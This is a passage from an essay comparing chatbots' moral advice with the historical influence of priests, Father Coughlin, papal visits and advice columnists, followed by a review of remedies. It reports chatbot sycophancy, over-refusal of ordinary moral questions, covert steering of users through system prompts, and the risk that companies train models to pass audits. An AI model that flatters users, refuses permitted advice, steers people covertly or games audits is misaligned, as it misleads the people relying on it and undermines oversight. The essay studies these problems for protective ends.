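The bishops also warned constantly against communism, but Catholics were as likely as Protestants to vote Communist. Spenkuch and Tillmann explain this with a simple model. Voters get more satisfaction from voting for a party the closer it is to their own political position. Catholics who vote for any party other than the Catholic Centre Party also face a penalty, in guilt or trouble with the priest. The Centre Party stood somewhat right of centre, so the penalty kept many right-leaning Catholics loyal, but left-leaning Catholics were too far from the party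 for the penalty to change their vote.

If the model is right, even a powerful Church mostly influenced people who already had some sympathy with the alternative it offered. The penalty also makes the 28 points a poor guide to chatbots' influence. Dana faces no penalty for ignoring ChatGPT, which can't shame her in front of her neighbours. The religious gap was 10 to 14 points smaller in cities, where priests would have found it harder to monitor people.

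While the bishops opposed Hitler, their shared influence protected many Catholics from a terrible choice. That protection depended on a small number of men, and it failed nearly everywhere at once when they changed their position.

### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics during the Depression. By the mid-1930s he had about 30 million listeners a week, though he had no power to punish them. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) measured how his attacks on President Franklin Roosevelt affected the 1936 vote.

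Stations may have chosen to broadcast Coughlin where people already agreed with him. Wang therefore compared counties that would have received the programme equally well over flat ground, but whose signals differed because of hills and mountains. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about 2.4 points lower. In the quarter of counties with the most Catholics, it was about 3.4 points lower. The signal didn't predict votes in the four elections before 1936, and signals from stations that didn't carry Coughlin had no comparable effect.

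The effect on each listener was much larger, because most people didn't listen. A signal one standard deviation stronger added about 12.1 regular listeners per 100 people. Without Coughlin, an estimated 70.7% of voters would have chosen Roosevelt, so the share of these potential Roosevelt voters that Coughlin won over was

$$\frac{2.4}{12.1 \times 0.707} \approx 0.28$$

The margin of error is wide, from about 11% to 46%. The calculation also attributes the whole effect to regular listeners. If some people changed their vote after hearing him occasionally, or after talking to a neighbour who listened, the rate among regular listeners was lower.

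Coughlin persuaded people despite rebuttals and the record of his earlier opinions. His words were public, so anyone could answer them and see that he had reversed his position on Roosevelt. In 1933 he told listeners that the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin", and about two-thirds of his references to the president that year were favourable and none were hostile. In 1936 nearly 80% were hostile.

Attempts to restrain Father Coughlin took about a decade. CBS dropped his programme in 1931 after he refused to tone it down, so he bought time on individual stations and built his own network. In late 1939, when he was broadcasting antisemitic propaganda, the radio industry adopted a rule against discussing controversial issues in sponsored programmes. The rule pushed him off the air in 1940. The Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin* recounts that the federal government banned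 his newspaper from the post in 1942, and that on 1 May that year Archbishop Edward Mooney ordered him to stop everything except parish work. He obeyed, and PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022) quotes him explaining many years later that he could have resisted with the people's support, but "my church had spoken".

Taking Coughlin off the air didn't undo his influence. Wang found that places with better reception of his broadcasts were still less favourable to Roosevelt afterwards, by about three points in 1944, and had also bought fewer war bonds.

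### The pope and contraception

Pope John Paul II visited Brazil for ten days in October 1991 and spoke often about marriage and children. Interviewers for a large health survey happened to be questioning Brazilian women in the weeks before, during and after the visit. Bassi and Rasul (2017), in *Persuasion*, compared the women's answers. Intentions to use contraception fell by more than 40% from their level before the visit, and unprotected sex became 30% more frequent. Births rose nine months later, by an amount equal to 1.6% of the babies born that year.

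Later surveys showed that women had changed the timing of their births but not how many children they had in total. A strong immediate effect on people's intentions can therefore have little effect on how their lives turn out, so experiments that question people just after they have talked to a chatbot may overstate its lasting influence. But having a child earlier than planned still matters to the person involved.

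Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Church's ban on artificial contraception in his 1968 letter *Humanae Vitae*, but many Catholics ignored it. *The power of Papal persuasion* (American Economic Association, 2017) reports that in Brazil, which had more Catholics than any other country, the fertility rate fell from 4.4 children per woman in 1980 to 2.9 in 1991, largely because of family planning services and sterilisation, which the Church also forbids. Population Matters, a charity that campaigns for family planning, describes about fifty priests in the Washington area who also rejected the ban immediately. The Church disciplined 39 of them.

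A broader study found more lasting effects than Bassi and Rasul did. Iyer, Lopez de mesa Moyano and Moorthy (2024), in *Religion and Demography*, examined 16 visits by John Paul II to 13 Latin American countries. Conceptions didn't rise in the month of the visit, but two to five years later they were 10% to 40% higher after all but one visit. Most of the extra births were first births. The content of the speeches seemed to matter, since births rose more where the pope had talked about marriage, abortion or contraception and less where he had condemned sex before marriage.

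These estimates compare the same women before and after a visit, so they depend on separating the pope's influence from everything else that changed over several years. The effect was larger in the regions he visited, which is some evidence that the visits contributed to it. However, a summary by the Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame lists non-Catholic households among those that responded most. That fits poorly with the idea that people were deferring to the head of their church. Iyer and colleagues also cite a study of papal visits in Italy, where abortions fell but births didn't rise.

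Even if the larger estimates are right, the effects were small compared with the overall decline in births. The average number of births per woman in Latin America fell from 5.9 in 1960 to 2.2 in 2010. People deciding about contraception had strong interests of their own, daily experience of the consequences, and doctors and spouses to talk to. Dana has some of these protections when she thinks about her friend's marriage, but fewer when she asks about a dilemma she has never faced.

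### Advice columns

Newspaper advice began in London with the *Athenian Mercury*, which the bookseller John Dunton published from 1691 to 1697. Readers sent in anonymous questions about courtship, conscience, religion and science. Dunton and a few friends wrote the answers, presenting themselves as a learned "Athenian Society". The satirist Tom Brown soon launched a rival paper that mocked their answers.

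The best-known American advice columnists were twin sisters. Eppie Lederer wrote as Ann Landers from 1955 until her death in 2002, and Pauline Phillips started Dear Abby in 1956. Each column eventually ran in more than a thousand newspapers. A common estimate puts Ann Landers's readership at about 90 million, but such estimates count everyone who might have seen the column, whether or not they read it.

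In April 1971 Lederer asked her readers to write to their senators in support of a bill to expand cancer research. Mary Lasker, a wealthy campaigner for medical research, had encouraged her to write the column. Estimates of how many letters followed range from about 300,000 to a million, and President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act that December. The bill already had powerful supporters, so the letters may not have decided the matter. Writing to a senator is also a much smaller step than leaving a husband, and even a million letters would have come from a small percentage of her readers. The letters made such an impression because they all reached the Senate at about the same time and asked for the same thing.

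Lederer also changed her mind in public. After years of urging unhappy couples to stay together, she came to accept divorce more readily, and in 1975 she told readers that her own marriage was ending. She softened her view that homosexuality was an illness. Readers who had followed her earlier advice got no compensation, but they could see that she no longer stood by it. If a company retrains a chatbot and its advice on divorce changes, nobody tells the people who asked earlier.

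The advice columns are a good record of what Americans heard about private life. *Confidential to America* (2008), by the media scholar David Gudelunas, uses them to study how newspapers taught the public about sex. But the columns are weak evidence of how much they influenced readers. The columnists printed a tiny fraction of their letters and chose the ones that made good reading, so a reader who wrote back to say that the advice had saved her marriage was more likely to appear than one who had ignored it. Researchers also have nothing like the hills in Wang's study to separate the effect of the columns from the wider changes in attitudes that the columnists were following.

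### How chatbots compare

The table compares the advisers on the features that might have restrained them. The entries for earlier advisers are generalisations, and individual priests and newspapers varied a great deal.

| Feature | Delphic oracle | Confessor | Columnist | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known author | A priestess speaking for a god | Often the local priest | A pen name | A company and many unnamed contributors |
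| Public answers | For cities, often | No, but the manuals were in print | Yes | No |
| Training and discipline | Could lose her post | Training, bishops and Church courts | Editors could drop the column | The company can retrain or withdraw it |
| Confidentiality | Little | A strict duty of secrecy | Anonymous, but in print | Private from friends, but the company holds the chat |
| Rival advisers | Other oracles | Other priests and authors | Other columns | Other chatbots |
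| Personal tailoring | Little | A great deal | Some | A great deal |
| Cost | A long journey | Time and embarrassment | A stamp and a long wait | Little or nothing |

Chatbots do better on several of these. Dana can ask one at two in the morning, for free, about something she would be ashamed to tell a priest she will see on Sunday. She can get a second opinion from a rival company's chatbot a minute later. Researchers can also test chatbots far more thoroughly than anyone could test the clergy. They can give a chatbot the same dilemma 60 times in slightly different words, which a confessor would notice, and compare its answers with those of a copy given other instructions.

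Chatbots can also be corrected faster. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, while the Church took 23 years to condemn the opinions that Pascal had ridiculed. But the fault in OpenAI's update was so obvious that users were complaining about it, and the company decided for itself what counted as a fault. The Church also judged its own confessors, but Coughlin faced broadcasters and a government that he didn't control. Outside control has its own dangers, since a government that can ban a demagogue's newspaper from the post can also ban an honest newspaper.

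Knowing who wrote the advice was a weaker check than it seems. Dunton's learned society barely existed, and Ruth Crowley wrote as Ann Landers before Lederer took over the name. Rival advisers help someone who wants to find mistakes, but probabilism shows that they also help someone who wants an excuse. When CBS dropped Coughlin in 1931, it didn't silence him, because the network had rivals.

Of the restraints on earlier moral advisers, public scrutiny of their answers applies least to chatbots. Pascal could attack the casuists because they had published their opinions under their own names. When Lederer reused old letters as if they were new, a newspaper editor noticed, and in 1982 she had to admit it. Only Dana and the company can see her conversation, so no stranger will object if she gets bad advice. Researchers' tests partly make up for this, but they mostly use standard questions and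 can't reproduce what a chatbot's memory has stored about a particular person.

Confidentiality is a benefit in itself, but it also adds to the problem. Confession had the same drawback, which the ruling of 1661 tried to address. A priest had a religious duty never to repeat what he heard, whereas chatbot companies store conversations and analyse them, though mostly with automated tools.

Some earlier moral advisers also had wide reach. In a 1938 Gallup poll, 27.5% of Americans said they had listened to Coughlin regularly before the 1936 election. Pew found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Chatbots are unusual in combining this kind of reach with private, personal answers. Coughlin and Lederer reached millions but told all of them the same thing, while a confessor could adapt his advice to each penitent but could hear only a limited number of people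 in a week.

Among earlier moral advisers, the Catholic Church came closest to combining private advice with central control, through thousands of confessors who followed common rules. But the Church relied on those priests to carry out its instructions, and they could refuse. Some priests in Germany ignored their bishops' warnings about the Nazis, and some in Washington rejected the ban on contraception, so disobedience could do harm as well as good. A company can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt without the consent of thousands of intermediaries. The model may not follow an instruction that conflicts with its training, but often the same company trained it.

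## What would reduce the risk

Most proposed remedies try to make people less ready to defer to chatbots or to replace two checks that chatbots lack. A confessor could refuse to pass on his bishop's orders, and readers of an advice column could see when the columnist changed her mind. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on moral advice.

### Labels and warnings

Telling users that they are talking to a machine is easy, but the trolley experiments suggest that it isn't enough. People followed the advice even when they knew that it came from ChatGPT, although disclosure is meant to make them give the advice less weight and use their own judgment.

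Labels did no better in two experiments on political questions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, whether it named an AI, a human expert or nobody. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested live chats that carried an AI disclosure and the EU's label for AI-generated content. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, although 97.8% of people remembered the label afterwards. The evidence isn't uniform. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists experiments in which arguments became less persuasive once people knew an AI had written them, though anyone who opens ChatGPT already knows they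 are using an AI.

A warning about what chatbots can do seems to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of 3,208 American participants a short notice that companies or others can prompt a chatbot to persuade and that it may present one side of an issue. All participants then discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their view. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general. The 48% is an average of percentage reductions. In points, the average reduction was about 2 from a shift of about 8, which is closer to a quarter than a half.

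Warnings did not stop people's attitudes from shifting in an experiment where an AI with a built-in slant suggested phrases to them as they wrote about social issues. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," the researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American. Perhaps people find it harder to resist a phrase they have already accepted into their own essay than an opponent in a conversation.

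A warning about moral advice could also do harm, because people can't tell from it which advice to distrust. For example, a chatbot might rightly urge a woman with a violent husband to leave him, and she would be worse off if a warning made her discount that advice.

### Declining to give verdicts

If a chatbot declines to give moral verdicts, no one can steer its verdicts. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, see two problems with training chatbots to decline. Chatbots may fail to recognise a moral dilemma, and everyday decisions contain so many dilemmas that a chatbot that always declined would be fairly useless.

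*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) provides good evidence of the first problem. Asked "Should I pull the lever?" in the switch dilemma, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. Asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", which is if anything more plainly a moral question, it answered yes 99% of the time. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, refused 86% of the time when the prompt only named the bridge dilemma, but never when the prompt described it.

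These were yes-or-no questions to models that are now old. Still, a rule against verdicts could easily apply to "Should I tell her?" but not to "Write a text to my sister saying I won't be at Dad's funeral", where the user has already settled a moral question and doesn't ask about it.

Refusing to give moral advice does the most harm to people who have nobody else they dare ask, such as a teenager whose parents are the problem. Refusing also leaves people with whatever they were already inclined to do, and someone who is about to cover up a theft would be better off being told plainly not to. It makes more sense for chatbots to decline only to settle questions on which thoughtful people disagree, such as abortion, and still tell a schoolgirl that what her friends are doing is bullying.

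### Questions and considerations in place of verdicts

Chatbots could instead help people reach their own verdict, as Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. This targets deference directly. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of getting existing models to do this. One was to add a line to the prompt about what the user wants, for example that she wants to figure the matter out herself. In a variation, the model picked the user's goal from three options before replying. The other was to train four small open models further, so that they preferred replies that leave the judgment to the user.

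Both methods made replies less like verdicts, but when commercial models had to infer the user's goal, about half the time they inferred that she wanted a fast answer. The less verdict-like replies were also slightly less popular. When 198 people compared pairs of replies, they chose the less verdict-like one 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how either kind of reply affected people's reasoning.

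People say they want this kind of help. Of the 52 people who donated their chat histories, 22 leaned towards a chatbot that helps them reach their own conclusion, only 6 leaned towards one that tells them what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two. But when they need to decide something soon, they may still want to be given an answer.

Users may also tolerate more disagreement than companies assume. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40% of the choices, argued from the value that mattered more to the participant but recommended the option that this value seemed to count against. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred option from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation.

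The best trial of a chatbot that only asks questions concerns politics. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes with such a chatbot, write down their thoughts alone, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Participants then discussed a policy, such as police use of facial recognition, in groups of three. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group on an index of how well people justify their claims and respect the other side. Writing down thoughts alone didn't detectably improve scores, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme.

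The same AI model, Gemma 4, questioned the participants and graded the discussions, so its grades may have favoured people who had picked up its phrasing. The researchers checked samples of the grading against a second model and human readers. The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed.

Two other experiments come closer to testing moral reasoning. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), people in discussion groups with a supportive AI teammate scored 0.86 on how well they backed their moral claims with reasons, compared with 0.76 in groups without AI, while a contrarian AI made no difference.

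The other, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) by BIT, a British behavioural research company, had 3,793 participants. Some used a chatbot instructed to encourage reflection and not to give answers. Those who judged the switch dilemma before the bridge dilemma then gave more similar verdicts on the two. This is an improvement only if the two cases really are alike, which a Kantian would deny. Only 65% of the people assigned to the reflective chatbot finished, against 94% of those with no chatbot, so those who remained may have been more patient to begin with. Only 70% of those assigned to a chatbot that gave direct advice finished, which suggests that people mostly disliked having to chat at all.

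Nobody has yet tested whether such a chatbot helps people reason better about a moral problem of their own. Asking questions also doesn't prevent steering. The covert chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues steered people partly by asking them questions.

### Teaching people about AI and ethics

A longer lesson might have a more lasting effect than a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which people play a language model in training. They predict words, imitate model answers and learn to choose the reply that earns the higher reward. The 274 participants either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or nudged them towards a particular hotel. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who watched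 the video, but the plausible range is 4% to 65%.

Among people who paid, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than those who had not ($72 against $63) and less to the scammer ($43 against $61). This is consistent with the game teaching discernment rather than general suspicion. But because the comparison includes only people who paid, the differences may reflect who chose to pay rather than an effect of the game.

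Krügel and colleagues think people also need "ethical literacy", because those with firm convictions will rely less on a chatbot. This is plausible, since doubt was the best predictor of who changed sides in the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, but nobody has tested it. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes only three pilot studies of structured ethical discussions, which were meant for people who supervise AI rather than those who ask it for advice. Whoever writes an ethics course for a whole school system also gains some of the influence that the course is meant to resist.

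Showing people their own chatbot habits may help. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, 52 people who had donated their chats saw an analysis of them, and 19 then said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts. The researchers didn't check whether they did.

### Consistency audits

An audit can expose steering that no single user could notice. Most of the method below comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, with some precautions from Himmelreich.

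1. Collect quarrels and write each from both parties' sides. Both versions need the same facts, including those that embarrass the narrator.
2. Have two people check that the conflict is unchanged. If an AI drafts the versions, use a different model from the one on trial, since models may favour their own prose.
3. Run each version many times, in fresh conversations with memory off, in the app that the public uses.
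4. Calculate how often two answers to the *same* version disagree. This is the noise level.
5. Calculate how often answers to the two *different* versions disagree, and subtract the noise.
6. Count refusals and unclear replies instead of discarding them. Repeat everything with other wordings of the question and on other dates.

Suppose the chatbot blames the first party with probability $p$ when she tells the story and $q$ when the other party does. The flip rate between the versions is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. The noise, averaged over the two versions, is $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

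$$\text{excess flips} = (p-q)^2$$

The table applies this to three invented cases with 20 runs of each version, treating the observed shares as $p$ and $q$.

| Case | First party blamed in her own version | First party blamed in the other's version | Flip rate | Noise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana kept quiet about the affair | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
| A sister hasn't repaid a loan | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
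| A bridesmaid missed the wedding | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 26% | 25% | 1 point |

An auditor who ran each version of the loan case once would see the verdict flip half the time and might blame the wording, when the model gives each verdict about equally often under either wording. In Dana's case, by contrast, a gap as wide as 4 against 14 would turn up less than 1% of the time if it made no difference who told the story. The chatbot's answers there also favour the storyteller, and if most cases lean that way, the fault is probably sycophancy.

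The example takes 120 short conversations and fifty cases would take 2,000, so cost is no obstacle. The bigger weakness is that a chatbot that gives consistently bad advice passes. If its system prompt included an instruction to favour silence, its answers to both versions of Dana's story would shift together and the excess could be zero. Auditors can catch that only by comparing its answers across dates or with those of a copy that lacks the instruction. They should also keep some cases secret, or companies could train their models to pass.

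### Openness about steering

Publishing a chatbot's rules and instructions makes it harder to steer the chatbot without users knowing. Anthropic publishes a constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and dated versions of Claude's core system prompt. OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec* and revises it openly, but that document is a set of principles rather than the text ChatGPT receives. After the "white genocide" incident in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, but that didn't prevent the July episode.

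More is hidden than the parts of Claude's prompt that Willison found missing. None of the three companies publishes all its training data or the reward scores that shaped its models, and other businesses write their own prompts for apps built on those models. But publishing a full prompt would help people who want to get round a chatbot's safeguards, and text about a particular user has to stay private.

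A change log would at least let people know that advice they relied on might now be different. A model's name isn't enough to tell them, because its answers can change while the name stays the same. Himmelreich tested the same dated version of GPT-4o on the same trolley question nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. The cause is unknown, though OpenAI may have changed the safety filters around the model. OpenAI's programming interface returns a code identifying the configuration used for each reply, which would help auditors but not a user like Dana.

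It isn't clear how much disclosure would protect the people who read it. In their second study, Orchinik and Rand told some participants which way the chatbot would argue. This worked no better than the general warning, as far as they could detect. Disclosure may do more good by informing journalists, researchers and rival companies, who have the time to look for a pattern. They would also need access to check what a company publishes, because a false or incomplete prompt looks the same as a true one.

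### Training for stable values

A model with more stable values would be harder to sway by rewording, flattery and perhaps even a hostile system prompt. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some training meant to instil such values carries over to new situations. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models themselves almost stopped misbehaving in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

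These results concern how a model behaves, but they don't measure whether its advice to Dana stays the same when she rewords the question. Anthropic has since sounded less hopeful. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote for its interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

Instructing a model not to flatter is even less reliable. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), such an instruction left sycophancy largely unchanged and made it worse in some models. Reducing sycophancy may also make models less responsive to trustworthy sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that gave way less often to a user's assertion also tended to give way less often to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. The tests used factual questions, but a moral adviser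 that ignored new facts would also be a serious problem.

Giving a chatbot stable values also doesn't stop it from influencing all its users in the same direction. If those values are wrong, consistent advice is worse than inconsistent advice, because it pushes everyone toward the same mistakes.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The ban applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that

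- materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
- lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and
- cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

A law firm that secretly planted advice to divorce might meet all these conditions. Ordinary flattery probably wouldn't, because it comes from training on approval rather than from a purposeful technique. The second condition would also be hard to prove, since nobody knows what Dana would have done without the chatbot.

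The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for that duty. This kind of disclosure had no detectable effect on persuasion, but it does protect people who would otherwise think they were writing to a human counsellor.

American state laws on chatbots mostly address companionship and mental health. New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires them to remind users regularly that they aren't human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for children. Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy on its own since August 2025. These laws could prevent some serious harm, but none requires a chatbot to give the same verdict to both sides of a quarrel or to disclose who chose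 its values. A law that did would give officials a say in which moral answers are acceptable, which was also a problem with the American order on "woke AI".

### What one person can do today

According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users report responding to sycophancy by asking again to verify an answer, requesting alternatives, changing the chatbot's instructions and using it less. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests letting users limit how far a chatbot adapts to them, which they can already do by switching memory off.

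| Step | Tested or untested |
|---|---|
| Remember that someone may have prompted the chatbot to persuade you | Tested on political persuasion, where a written warning helped; untested on moral advice |
| Ask it to question you before it gives an opinion | Tested on policy discussions, with a chatbot built for the purpose; untested on personal dilemmas |
| Tell it not to flatter you | Tested on models, and unreliable |
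| Tell the story again from the other person's side | Tested as a way to expose inconsistent verdicts; untested as a way to decide better |
| Switch memory off for the question | Tested on models, where user profiles often raised sycophancy; untested on people's decisions |
| Write down your own view first | Untested on moral advice; in the policy trial, writing alone made views slightly more extreme |
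| Ask someone who knows the people involved | Untested against a chatbot |

For Dana, telling the story from her friend's side is probably the best of these. Even if the chatbot's verdict doesn't change, Dana has to describe what it was like for her friend to sign a mortgage with a man whose affair Dana already knew about.
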